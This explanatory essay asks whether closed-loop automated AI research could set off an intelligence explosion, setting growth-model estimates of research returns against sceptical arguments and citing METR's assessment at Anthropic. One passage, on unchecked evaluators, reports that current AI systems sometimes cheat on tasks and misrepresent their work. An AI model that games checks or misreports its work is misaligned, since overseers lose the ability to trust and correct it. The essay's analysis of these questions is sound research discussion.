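# Automating AI Research in a Closed Loop: Whether It Could Produce Superintelligence, and Whether Labs Should Build Toward It

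## What a closed research loop is, and what is in dispute

AI companies now use their own AI systems to do much of the work of building the next ones. The systems write code, run experiments and analyse results, while human researchers decide what to work on and check the results. In a closed research loop, AI systems would propose, run and judge AI research and use the findings to build their successors, with little or no human work in between. Nobody has publicly shown such a loop at a leading company. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the think tank RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

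The loop interests people because a better AI system might also be a better AI researcher, so each turn could speed up the next. Some people expect this to end in superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. Others expect the process to slow down or stall. People also disagree about whether anyone should attempt it.

### One turn of the loop

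For example, a researcher might suspect that adding worked mathematics to a language model's training text would make the model better at programming too.

She has picked that question over a hundred others, and labs have found picking the hardest part of the job to hand over. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, divides this work into two parts. The first is judging existing proposals. Researchers can test models on this, and the results so far are poor. On SoundnessBench, a benchmark of 1,099 research proposals that human reviewers had scored, twelve leading models were too optimistic to screen proposals on their own. The second part is coming up with the candidates and noticing when a question that still scores well is no longer worth answering. Chen and colleagues do not think a benchmark like SoundnessBench can capture this second part.

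Next she designs the experiment. She will train two small models, identical except for the mathematics, and compare them on programming problems that neither has seen. An AI system that closes this step turns a hunch into a fair comparison that the lab can afford. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that AI systems can in some situations predict better than human experts which research ideas will pan out. (Their 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies doing the automating.)

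The next step is writing the code, which is already heavily automated. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says AI wrote over 80% of the code it approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Then the experiment has to be run. AI agents, which are models that use tools over many steps, can queue the jobs, watch for crashes and fix what breaks, though OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people complete in hours or days. An agent's speed alone also doesn't shorten the hours it takes to train the two small models.

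Suppose the model with the extra mathematics solves 3% more problems. The gain could be luck, it might not hold in a model a thousand times larger, or some of the test problems may have slipped into the training text. Chen and colleagues call anything that judges a piece of work an "evaluator", whether it is a test suite, a proof checker, a second model or a person. They found that self-improvement is strongest where the evaluator is hard to fool, as with code that either runs or doesn't, and weakest where a model assesses itself. Closing this step means trusting an evaluator that no person checks. Chan and colleagues note that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, so this trust would need to be justified.

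In the last step, researchers combine the finding with many others in the recipe for the next model. A large training run can take three months or more. To automate this step, AI systems would decide which changes to include, launch the run, and give the finished model the next research question. The generation time, which is the time from one system to the successor it helped build, limits how often the loop can compound. Small versions of this step already exist. One published system ran several rounds of tuning on a mid-sized model without human involvement, although people had set the objective.

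### Degrees of closure

Chen and colleagues sort loops by who approves a change. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human *on* the loop, the system selects changes using an automatic signal, and people audit the outcomes and decide what to release. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers they cover fall in the second group, but this is weak evidence about frontier labs, which publish only part of their work.

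Anthropic has its own scale, based on the kind of work people hand over to AI. Before 2023, people wrote all the code. Chatbots then began to help, and later agents wrote code by themselves. Agents now delegate to other agents, and in the last stage they would design and train their successors. The company says Claude "leads" 26% of its model research and development. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision.

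Removing people is also not quite the same as closing the loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines "operational closure" as the fraction of the potential gain from better AI that survives the whole development pipeline. A lab where people quickly check and merge good AI ideas can have high closure, while a lab whose agents work alone can have low closure if their results fail evaluation or never reach the next model. Counts of autonomous work don't measure closure because they record who did the work, not what happened to the results.

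RAND's paper adds its own taxonomy of activity that bears on self-improvement, but outsiders would struggle to place any lab in such a taxonomy. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how much research the labs have automated, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of a model's gains come from AI-generated ideas.

### From Good's argument to the labs' roadmaps

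I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, argued in 1965 that a machine smarter than any human could design even better machines. He wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a split among people who watch today's labs. Some see AI-assisted research as the early stages of Good's loop, while others see it as a fairly mundane use of tools.

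The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls its origin unclear but credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, with popularising it from 2001 onwards and plausibly with coining it. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Yudkowsky meant self-improvement that increases a system's *capacity to improve*, rather than its score on some task. Jürgen Schmidhuber gave the idea its strictest form in 2007 with the Gödel machine, a hypothetical agent that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change is beneficial.

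In 2023, OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, which set out how the company would assess dangerous capabilities, warned of a model that improves itself and so becomes able to make further improvements. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* contrasts that warning with an industry that now pursues self-improving AI as a goal. In February 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball, in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, called agents that build their own next versions a public milestone on every frontier lab's roadmap. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI assessed it as the company's first externally released model to meet the framework's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

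### Improving an answer, a target or the improver

The term has become looser as it has spread. The Los Angeles Times reports that some labs use it for any contribution by AI to improving models, while others use it only for fully autonomous work. Under the looser definition, little is new: John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the newspaper that for years people have used one generation of models to write code for the next.

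It helps to separate three activities. In the first, a model can improve its *answer* by drafting, criticising the draft and revising it. The user may get a better text, but the model is no different afterwards. The improvement can also be uneven. Chen and colleagues cite a study of nine models translating literature, in which revision improved fluency, style and terminology more, and more consistently, than faithfulness to the original.

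A system can instead work toward a *fixed target*. Google's AlphaEvolve writes candidate programs, an automatic scorer ranks them, and the best ones seed the next round. It found faster code for matrix multiplication, the basic arithmetic of neural networks, and Google used its discoveries in its own AI infrastructure, so its output has fed into AI development. But it is still what Chen and colleagues call bounded self-refinement, in which the external measure stays fixed and the search converges.

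Recursive self-improvement, in Yudkowsky's sense, requires that the improved system also be better at making the next improvement. A fair test would give the old and new versions the same fresh improvement task and the same budget, then compare how far each gets. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, argues that repeated optimisation alone does not establish recursive self-improvement. It finds systems that, in limited settings, improved how they produce later updates, but none that establishes reliably accelerating self-improvement.

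*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) identified 114 studies that had built and tested some kind of improving loop. In 90 of them, the researchers call their own loop recursive self-improvement. A high share is expected because the search looked for papers that use the phrase, but 90 such claims are still in some tension with Wu and colleagues' "limited settings".

### What the loop improves, and what it uses up

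To judge whether AI progress is speeding up, researchers need a way to measure it. Cunningham and colleagues use algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute (computing power) needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches the same capability with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. One measure is the training compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Better algorithms cut that compute by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so efficiency doubled about every nine months. Cunningham and colleagues grant that this measure is narrow, because it leaves out abilities other than predicting text and because some algorithmic gains depend on scale.

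Chan and colleagues distinguish efficiency in training a model from efficiency in running it. With a fixed stock of chips, a lab can use more efficient training to produce a more capable automated researcher, and more efficient running to run more copies of the one it already has. Nobody has a good way to convert one gain into the other, so every estimate based on a single efficiency number is somewhat uncertain.

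Labs use their chips in several ways. Training compute goes into the final run that produces a model. Experimental compute tests research ideas, like the two small models in the example. Inference compute runs finished models, whether they answer customers or work as automated researchers. A lab could have enough inference compute to run a million AI researchers but too little experimental compute to test their ideas.

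Better chips would help, but they take years to develop and need factories to make. Software improvements can feed back into the research process almost immediately, so Chan and colleagues focus on a software intelligence explosion, which is driven by better algorithms, data and code alone while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed.

### Automation, acceleration and explosion

Good inferred an intelligence explosion directly from a machine that can design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues break that inference into steps. They call research *automatable* when AI can autonomously make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost. Even then, a lab may keep its human researchers because of regulation or slow adoption.

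*Self-sustaining acceleration* is the further claim that AI systems can by themselves speed up progress, without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. Full automation does not guarantee this, because a fully automated lab would still slow down if new ideas got harder to find faster than its AI researchers got better at finding them. The standard growth model represents the balance between these two rates as a single ratio, the returns to research effort, or r. If no other constraint interferes, progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when it is below 1.

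The two groups define *explosion* differently. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the word for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, while Chan and colleagues use it to mean that AI compresses years of progress into months or less.

A hypothetical example shows how much these two senses differ. A lab freezes its staff and its chips, and its capabilities double in 12 months, then in 11, then in about 10, with each doubling taking a twelfth less time than the one before. This acceleration is self-sustaining from the start. The endless series of doublings fits into 144 months, so on paper the lab's capabilities become infinite after twelve years, which counts as an explosion for Cunningham and colleagues. Yet the pace takes nearly eleven of those years to rise tenfold, and for most of that time nobody would say that years of progress were being squeezed into months. Conversely, if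 progress runs twenty times faster for a year and then hits a physical limit, that is an explosion only for Chan and colleagues. No real process reaches infinity, so Chan and colleagues' sense is the one that matters in practice. They add that a software explosion in their sense requires self-sustaining acceleration, though the slow lab shows that such acceleration is not enough to produce one.

Progress can also speed up while the loop stays open. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment's main result, as reported in the Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen at about 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025. The scores come from Anthropic's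 version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number per model. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI but found that human researchers were still in control. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

Staff who used the company's strongest internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. That figure and the 1.9 figure both describe research uplift, the factor by which AI raises research output, but 1.9 is a measured pace for the company's models, not individuals' estimates of their own productivity. Anyone who quotes an uplift figure should say which kind it is.

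In *Iron Makes Iron*, Ball, who now works at OpenAI, interprets METR's result as "weak recursion", in which a technology is a key input to making more of itself, as iron tools were for smiths. He sees almost no evidence of "strong recursion", in which a technology plans and builds its successor on its own. He also points out that the labs have enormously expanded the inference compute on which their AI researchers run. If so, outside inputs were growing too, and a faster pace alone does not show that the acceleration could sustain itself.

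### The two questions

Could a closed research loop accelerate until it produced superintelligence?

- Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the Anthropic report, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.
- Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion is possible on preliminary and partly mixed evidence.
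- The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger even to sustain itself.
- Others expect a shortage of chips, data or research judgement to hold the loop back, however clever the models become.

People also disagree about whether a lab that puts safety first should make that loop its main goal, ahead of products and external deployment (releasing its systems to outside users). Believing that the loop could produce superintelligence does not settle this, since someone who believes it may want nobody to build the loop for that reason.

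- Supporters say that a careful lab should get there before careless ones and put its automated researchers to work on making AI safe.
- Those who favour products say that customers bring in the money for research, and that outside use exposes faults which internal deployment, the use of a system within the company that built it, would hide.
- Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, opposes the project outright and calls it probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity".
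- Ball would let labs go on using AI to improve AI, provided that humans keep real control over the successors and that large labs accept embedded outside evaluators and safety audits.

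## The case that automated research would set off an intelligence explosion

The argument for an intelligence explosion is that once a lab has an AI system that can do a researcher's job, it can run many copies of it on the chips it already owns. The copies would find better algorithms, which would let the lab run more copies, or smarter ones, on the same chips. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made this case in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), arguing that progress could accelerate through better software alone once AI does all of the research.

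Both men also co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, as did Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper describes the same feedback and concludes that it could radically accelerate AI progress.

### How many researchers a lab could run

Language models read and write text in short pieces called tokens, and a lab's inference compute limits how many tokens it can generate in a day. Chan and colleagues estimate that limit at about 10^13 (ten trillion) for OpenAI alone. To convert tokens into researchers, they take the number of tokens in one researcher's working day from RE-Bench, a benchmark that compares AI agents with human experts on AI research tasks. The models wrote an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours.

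Dividing ten trillion tokens by 500,000 tokens per working day gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The true number of tokens per working day could be ten times higher or lower, so Chan and colleagues give a range of 2 million to 200 million researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier labs employ today.

The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as an expert researcher would cost about as much to run as today's systems. It might cost much more, especially at first, but even at a hundred times the cost, the range would be 20,000 to 2 million. The estimate is probably also too high because it allocates all of OpenAI's inference compute to research and leaves none for customers. It also counts what the models wrote in up to eight hours, whether or not they completed a researcher's day of work. Still, the gap between thousands and millions leaves room for a lot of error.

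It is less clear how much all these researchers would add. Chan and colleagues argue in a thought experiment that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if the labs had a tenth as many human researchers, or if those researchers worked a tenth as fast, and few people would dispute this. But adding researchers may not help as much as losing them would hurt, because a lab works on its most promising ideas first, and extra researchers might get projects that nobody had thought worth running.

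The automated workforce would also keep growing. Chan and colleagues cite data showing that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of ability has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year, depending on the ability, though cheaper hardware accounts for part of this. They say that at full automation, even today's pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce by 100 within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

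### The growth model

To work out whether this growth would feed on itself, researchers borrow an equation from the economist Charles Jones. He used it in 1995 to describe how research raises the productivity of a whole economy. Others have since applied it to computer hardware, farming and medicine, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey the ways of fitting it to data. In Chan and colleagues' version it reads:

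dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of a lab's software, which existing estimates measure as algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. E is the effective amount of research labour, so a faster or better researcher counts as more than one.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much progress speeds up when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.7, progress is only about 1.6 times as fast, for instance because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder new ideas become to find. If β is 1, each time the software doubles in quality, the same researchers need twice as long to double it again.

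E depends on hiring in an ordinary lab, but on A in a closed loop. If models become twice as efficient to run, the lab can run twice as many automated researchers, so E = kA, where k is a constant. Chan and colleagues assume that effective labour also rises in proportion to A when *training* becomes more efficient, an assumption they call "potentially questionable".

Putting kA in place of E and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality, where c is another constant (k^λ):

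(1/A) × dA/dt = c × A^(λ−β)

The returns to research effort, r, are the ratio λ/β. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer.

Over the long run, the ratio r is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research effort. In a closed loop, each doubling of quality also doubles the effort. If r is 1.4, that extra effort is enough for another 1.4 doublings of quality, and the loop speeds up. If r is 0.7, the loop slows down.

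Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, defines r differently, as 1 + λ − β, the exponent on A in the equation for dA/dt after the substitution. His r and the ratio λ/β cross 1 at the same point and are almost equal when β is close to 1, so they are easy to confuse. But they can differ a lot. When λ is 0.7 and β is 0.35, the ratio is 2 and Ord's r is 1.35.

### From the exponents to a timetable

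Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. These values are averages of the central estimates for three areas of AI research in Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The exponents differ by 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

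The calculation starts with a first doubling of 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long better software alone takes to double training efficiency. The second doubling then takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and the ninth about two weeks. All nine take about 17 months. By then the pace would be more than ten times today's, and at ten times today's pace a lab makes a year's worth of current progress in about five weeks.

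The result depends heavily on λ. If λ is 0.7 and β stays at 1.01, then by the same formula each doubling takes 1.24 times as long as the one before. Nine doublings then take about nine years, including more than two years for the ninth.

The timeline also depends on the starting pace. Cunningham and colleagues measure efficiency by the compute needed to match GPT-2, and on that measure it has doubled only about every nine months. If the first doubling takes nine months, the nine doublings would take nearly three years under Chan and colleagues' exponents, instead of 17 months.

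Taken literally, the example from Chan and colleagues fits infinitely many doublings into 19 months. Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models believes that part. He compares it to exponential growth, which can describe the early stage of a process very well even if the process later levels off. Chan and colleagues likewise say that r must eventually fall below 1, because software will hit computational and physical limits. Their argument requires only that r stay above 1 long enough for the pace to rise a great deal. Their example also leaves out shortages of compute and data, tasks that AI can't yet do, and the months that a training run takes, all of which they discuss as things that could slow progress.

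### Where the estimates of r come from

Nobody has observed a fully automated lab, so estimates of r come from the history of human research. Erdil and colleagues show that when research effort and software quality both grow at steady rates, r equals the growth rate of quality divided by the growth rate of effort.

Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, applied this idea to computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. For quality, they used existing estimates of how fast software had improved in each area. For effort, they counted the papers that a public database files under each area. (Chan and colleagues describe the measure as the number of unique authors, but Ho and Whitfill's own account refers to papers.)

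The central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two areas are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so both include values below 1.

Other papers that find an explosion plausible don't add much independent support. Davidson and Houlden modeled the same feedback in more detail in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They acknowledge that both their paper and Eth and Davidson's draw heavily on estimates that Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. Besiroglu was also at Epoch AI, and he and Ho wrote *Estimating Idea Production* with a third researcher. The numbers behind all these papers therefore come from researchers at one institute, working with similar data.

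Ho and Whitfill are themselves quite critical of those data, because a count of language papers misses ideas from other fields. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses "residual connections", which owe a lot to work on computer vision. Adding all the vision papers would not fix this, since many of them have nothing to do with language models. Erdil and colleagues describe the same difficulty in computer chess, where research effort could mean the people working on the leading chess programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrower group usually grows much faster because it starts from a smaller base, and faster growth in effort means a lower r.

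Ho and Whitfill also tried a different measure of effort, based on OpenAI's staff and computing budget between 2022 and 2025. They estimated continuous growth rates of about 1.1 per year for software quality, 1.3 for compute spending and 0.85 for staff, and gave compute about two-thirds of the weight. Calculated from their figures, r is the growth of software quality divided by the weighted growth of the inputs, or about 0.96, just under the threshold of 1. But this measure is also incomplete, because it leaves out academic research that OpenAI used. Academic staff and computing have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise r. With errors of this size in both directions, the data don't show whether the true value is above or below 1.

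The estimates of r may also be too high for a loop where the stock of chips is fixed, because they come from years in which labs rapidly increased their compute. Some algorithms, such as the transformer, bring large gains when there is a lot of training compute but fairly small ones when there is little. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may therefore have come from the added chips. Ho and Whitfill's own rough correction for fixed compute cuts all their estimates to a third, which puts every one of them below 1.

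On the other hand, most estimates of r may be too low because they ignore improvements outside the main training run, such as later fine-tuning or better tools for agents. The estimates also measure training efficiency, while the number of automated researchers depends most directly on how efficiently they can be run. Chan and colleagues say that nobody knows whether r is similar for training and running models.

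For output, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of progress for each area, so they had to assume that progress was steady. Chess has far better records, with measurements of the Stockfish engine's playing strength going back to 2013. Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020 when its developers added neural networks, and an average would have hidden that jump. But good records of output are not enough. Erdil and colleagues report that in practice researchers often can't find any measure of effort that fits the data significantly better than λ = 0, which would mean that extra effort made no difference. Extra researchers surely make some difference, so the more likely explanation is that the data are too poor to measure how much.

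### Whether extra researchers could help that much

With λ at 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast. But economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because people who work in parallel duplicate each other's work and have to spend time coordinating, which Ord calls the "stepping-on-toes effect". A 2020 meta-analysis that Erdil and colleagues cite also found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research inputs in other fields.

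Ho and Whitfill accept that a λ above 1 is unrealistic. They say there is too little data to estimate each exponent well, but they hope the ratio between them is still about right. If it is, lowering λ to 0.7 while leaving β unchanged would be a mistake, since both exponents should shrink together. The table compares the cases. The first row is Chan and colleagues' example, and the others are calculated with their formula, keeping their first doubling time of 4.5 months.

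| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months |
| 0.70 | 0.505 | 1.39 | 87% | 25 months |
| 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 100% | 40 months |
| 0.70 | 1.01 | 0.69 | 124% | 111 months |

Progress still accelerates in the second row, but its pace takes about 32 months to rise tenfold, compared with roughly 17 in the original example. So someone who rejects λ = 1.40 but trusts the ratio should expect a slower explosion. They would have reason to expect no explosion only if they also doubted the ratio.

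A stranger problem with the model is that Chan and colleagues' timetable begins at today's pace, as if the AI researchers had merely replaced the human ones, even though their workforce estimate implies a huge jump in numbers. If a lab's research workforce grew a thousandfold overnight, progress would be about 16,000 times faster under the equation with λ at 1.40, and the software would double in quality every 12 minutes. With λ at 0.7, it would double about once a day. Neither rate is believable, because a large training run can take three months.

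Ho and Whitfill explain that the problem arises because Jones's equation has no limit on how much research can happen at once. Jones wrote it for economies in which the number of researchers and their output grow by a few percent a year. They note that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, could not produce infinite software progress in five minutes, because experiments take time and some discoveries have to come before others. They point to an alternative model by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the current quality of the software limits how much extra effort can achieve at any moment. This model is more realistic but harder to estimate.

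The jump in numbers also makes r = 1 a less sharp threshold than it looks. Davidson and Houlden model the initial speed-up from automation separately from r, and Ho and Whitfill note that r mainly governs the long run. In the slowest row of the table, if automation made research ten times faster on the first day, the pace would then fall with every doubling. Even so, the first nine doublings would take about 11 months, compared with more than three years at today's steady pace. Chan and colleagues treat self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for an intelligence explosion in their sense. That seems too strict if one large jump can produce years of progress in months.

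### More researchers or smarter ones

Good's original argument was about a machine that designs a *smarter* machine. The growth model mostly describes a lab running more and more copies of researchers at about the same level, so Ord calls it a model of a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that was the better use of their time.

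Chan and colleagues make a similar point. A very large number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius, and if so, gains in capability would add more to research than the model allows. Ho and Whitfill are less sure whether this raises or lowers r. They agree that endless copies of GPT-2 would change little, and that the returns to intelligence in research might be very high. But they think intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency. If research output is measured by intelligence instead of efficiency, then decades of growing effort have produced less of it, and r is lower. They know of little data on whether a researcher who is twice as smart is worth two researchers or twenty.

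Ho and Whitfill think more statistics on past research would now add little, and they want experiments instead, such as one testing how much software progress comes from better data. Chan and colleagues want labs to disclose how they divide their research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers, because a better estimate of r depends on those figures.

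## The case that self-improvement would slow down

Many people expect a slowdown for reasons that don't depend on estimating r. Doubts seem more common outside the labs. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at frontier labs. The sample is small, and only 25 of the 182 people they invited agreed to take part. It is also hard to know which group to trust, because lab staff see more of the evidence but also have more to gain from the idea.

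### Ideas get harder to find

For about half a century, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled roughly every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, showed how much effort went into keeping that pace steady: each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. (The Jones here is Charles Jones, whose equation underlies the growth model.)

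"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" defines research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. For chips, it fell by about 6.8% a year, according to the paper's 2017 working version, so it halved roughly every ten years. It fell by around 5% a year in research on crop yields and on reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. For the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. If AI research is similar, a lab would need more and more automated researchers just to stop progress from slowing.

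One reply is that a closed loop would supply the extra researchers. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the working paper, adds that chips had become about 32 million times denser over 25 doublings, so the need for more researchers is hardly surprising. Chip density grew by about 35% a year and the number of researchers by about 6.8%, so r in the growth model is roughly 5. The best-known example of ideas getting harder to find would therefore be far above the threshold for acceleration if denser chips could do the research themselves. For the whole US economy, r would be well below 1, because research effort grew by 4.3% a year and productivity by much less. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, so we can't tell from that alone whether a loop would slow down.

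In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad thinks that the growing difficulty of research would eventually outweigh improvements in the AI systems doing it. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easy fish are caught first, so even a better angler is left with the ones that are harder to catch. He grants that AI systems would escape one problem human researchers have, the growing body of knowledge that each new person has to learn. But he also expects bottlenecks. If a tenth of a process can't be sped up, the whole process can become at most ten times faster.

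Thorstad puts the burden of proof on those who expect an explosion, because accelerating growth often stops. His example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In a famous 1960 model that extrapolated this growth, population became infinite by 2026. Thorstad cites a projection that it will instead level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

But Thorstad is arguing against a strong claim, that growth will continue until machines are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. The explosion Chan and colleagues describe, in which years of progress take months, may not need to go much further than that, so someone could accept most of what Thorstad says and still expect a year or two of very fast progress.

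Thorstad argues that growth in computing hardware is a poor measure of growth in intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, yet few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration in which exponential growth in computing power produced, at best, linear gains in performance. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes the same pattern in language models, where ten times the compute might raise reliability from 90% to 99%, and the next tenfold increase only to 99.9%.

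But a linear gain on one scale can be an exponential gain on another. A model that gets 99% of its steps right makes its first mistake after about 100 steps on average. At 99.9%, it makes its first mistake after about 1,000, so a gain of less than one percentage point lets it do tasks ten times as long. Similarly, every extra 400 points in a chess rating multiplies a player's odds by ten. Thorstad is right to ask believers what they mean by intelligence, but his own evidence also depends on the choice of units. Nobody knows which unit best predicts how well a system will design its successor.

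In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), the AI researcher François Chollet tried to model the slowdown directly. He simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries of random value and difficulty, explored by one researcher after another, each with the same amount of effort to spend. The first made discoveries worth 801 points on average, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet then imagined an AI whose discoveries speed up its work but lose value exponentially, and its rate of progress fell towards zero.

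That result mostly follows from his assumptions. If the pool of discoveries is finite, progress has to stop eventually, and Chollet acknowledges that he had no data for the distributions. He also accepts that progress could be exponential at first if enough big discoveries remain. AI might still be at that stage. Ball reports Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's claim that human-led research makes a lab's use of compute about four times as efficient each year. Research effort has been growing as well, so this doesn't refute Chollet or Thorstad. Stronger evidence against them would be an r that stayed above 1 with AI researchers counted in the research effort.

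### A better mind in the same surroundings

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet argues that people solve problems mainly with resources outside their brains: language, books, computers, institutions and other people. A gifted child born 10,000 years ago would have learned one language of perhaps 5,000 words and never seen writing. Even with the same brain as a modern scientist, that child could not have done modern science.

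Chollet applies this to AI design, arguing that no individual could build an AI more intelligent than themselves, and that if humanity manages it, it will be the work of a whole civilisation over a long time. He expects an AI to face the same limit as any one of us. He also points out that people with extremely high IQs don't gain correspondingly extreme power, which suggests to him that brainpower isn't what holds us back. In an interview excerpted in AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, he accepts that recursive self-improvement is real but says it typically doesn't explode, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

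Salvaggio (2026) asks in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* what the "self" in self-improvement is. Chollet would answer that it is civilisation as a whole, which has long been improving its own tools without runaway acceleration.

The most thorough response is *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded. Its main objection is that Chollet's reasoning would also rule out things that have already happened. Chimpanzees depend on their surroundings too, yet humans became far more capable. All human brains have much the same design, so the gap between an average person and a genius is weak evidence of what a different design could do.

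MIRI's favourite example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. After three days it surpassed human players, who had built up their knowledge over generations. This weakens Chollet's argument less than it seems to, because Go was a perfect environment for learning. Each game took almost no resources, so the program could play as many as it needed, and the rules always settled who had won. AI research has no rules that always settle whether an idea worked, and its experiments use up scarce chips.

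Some of Chollet's supporting arguments are weak. He argues that general intelligence can't exist because of the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, objects that the theorem is a trivial statement about random problems. The real world is full of patterns, and a mind can be general by being good at finding them. Chollet also claims that no complex real-world system grows exponentially, but MIRI cites world GDP as a counterexample.

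MIRI argues more convincingly that every human child has to start learning from nothing, while software can be copied with everything it has learned. Unlike a gifted child born 10,000 years ago, a lab's next model would inherit much of humanity's written culture from its training text, and it could use the same tools as its predecessor.

But nobody can copy a data centre, or get the result of an experiment without running it. MIRI allows for this in a thought experiment where AI researchers' brains run 1,000 times faster, but progress might be only 50 times faster because they would still have to wait for computers. Chollet and MIRI therefore agree that something other than intelligence would limit the process, but disagree about how soon that would happen.

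A lab could test Chollet's view by keeping its staff, chips and tools fixed and replacing only the model that does the research. If each new model sped up research by at least as much as the one before, the surroundings would not yet be limiting progress. METR's work at Anthropic is some evidence against Chollet's claim that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Salvaggio notes that METR attributes 80% of the company's recent acceleration to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty". But the surroundings were changing at the same time, as labs were adding a lot of computing power.

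### One lab against the whole economy

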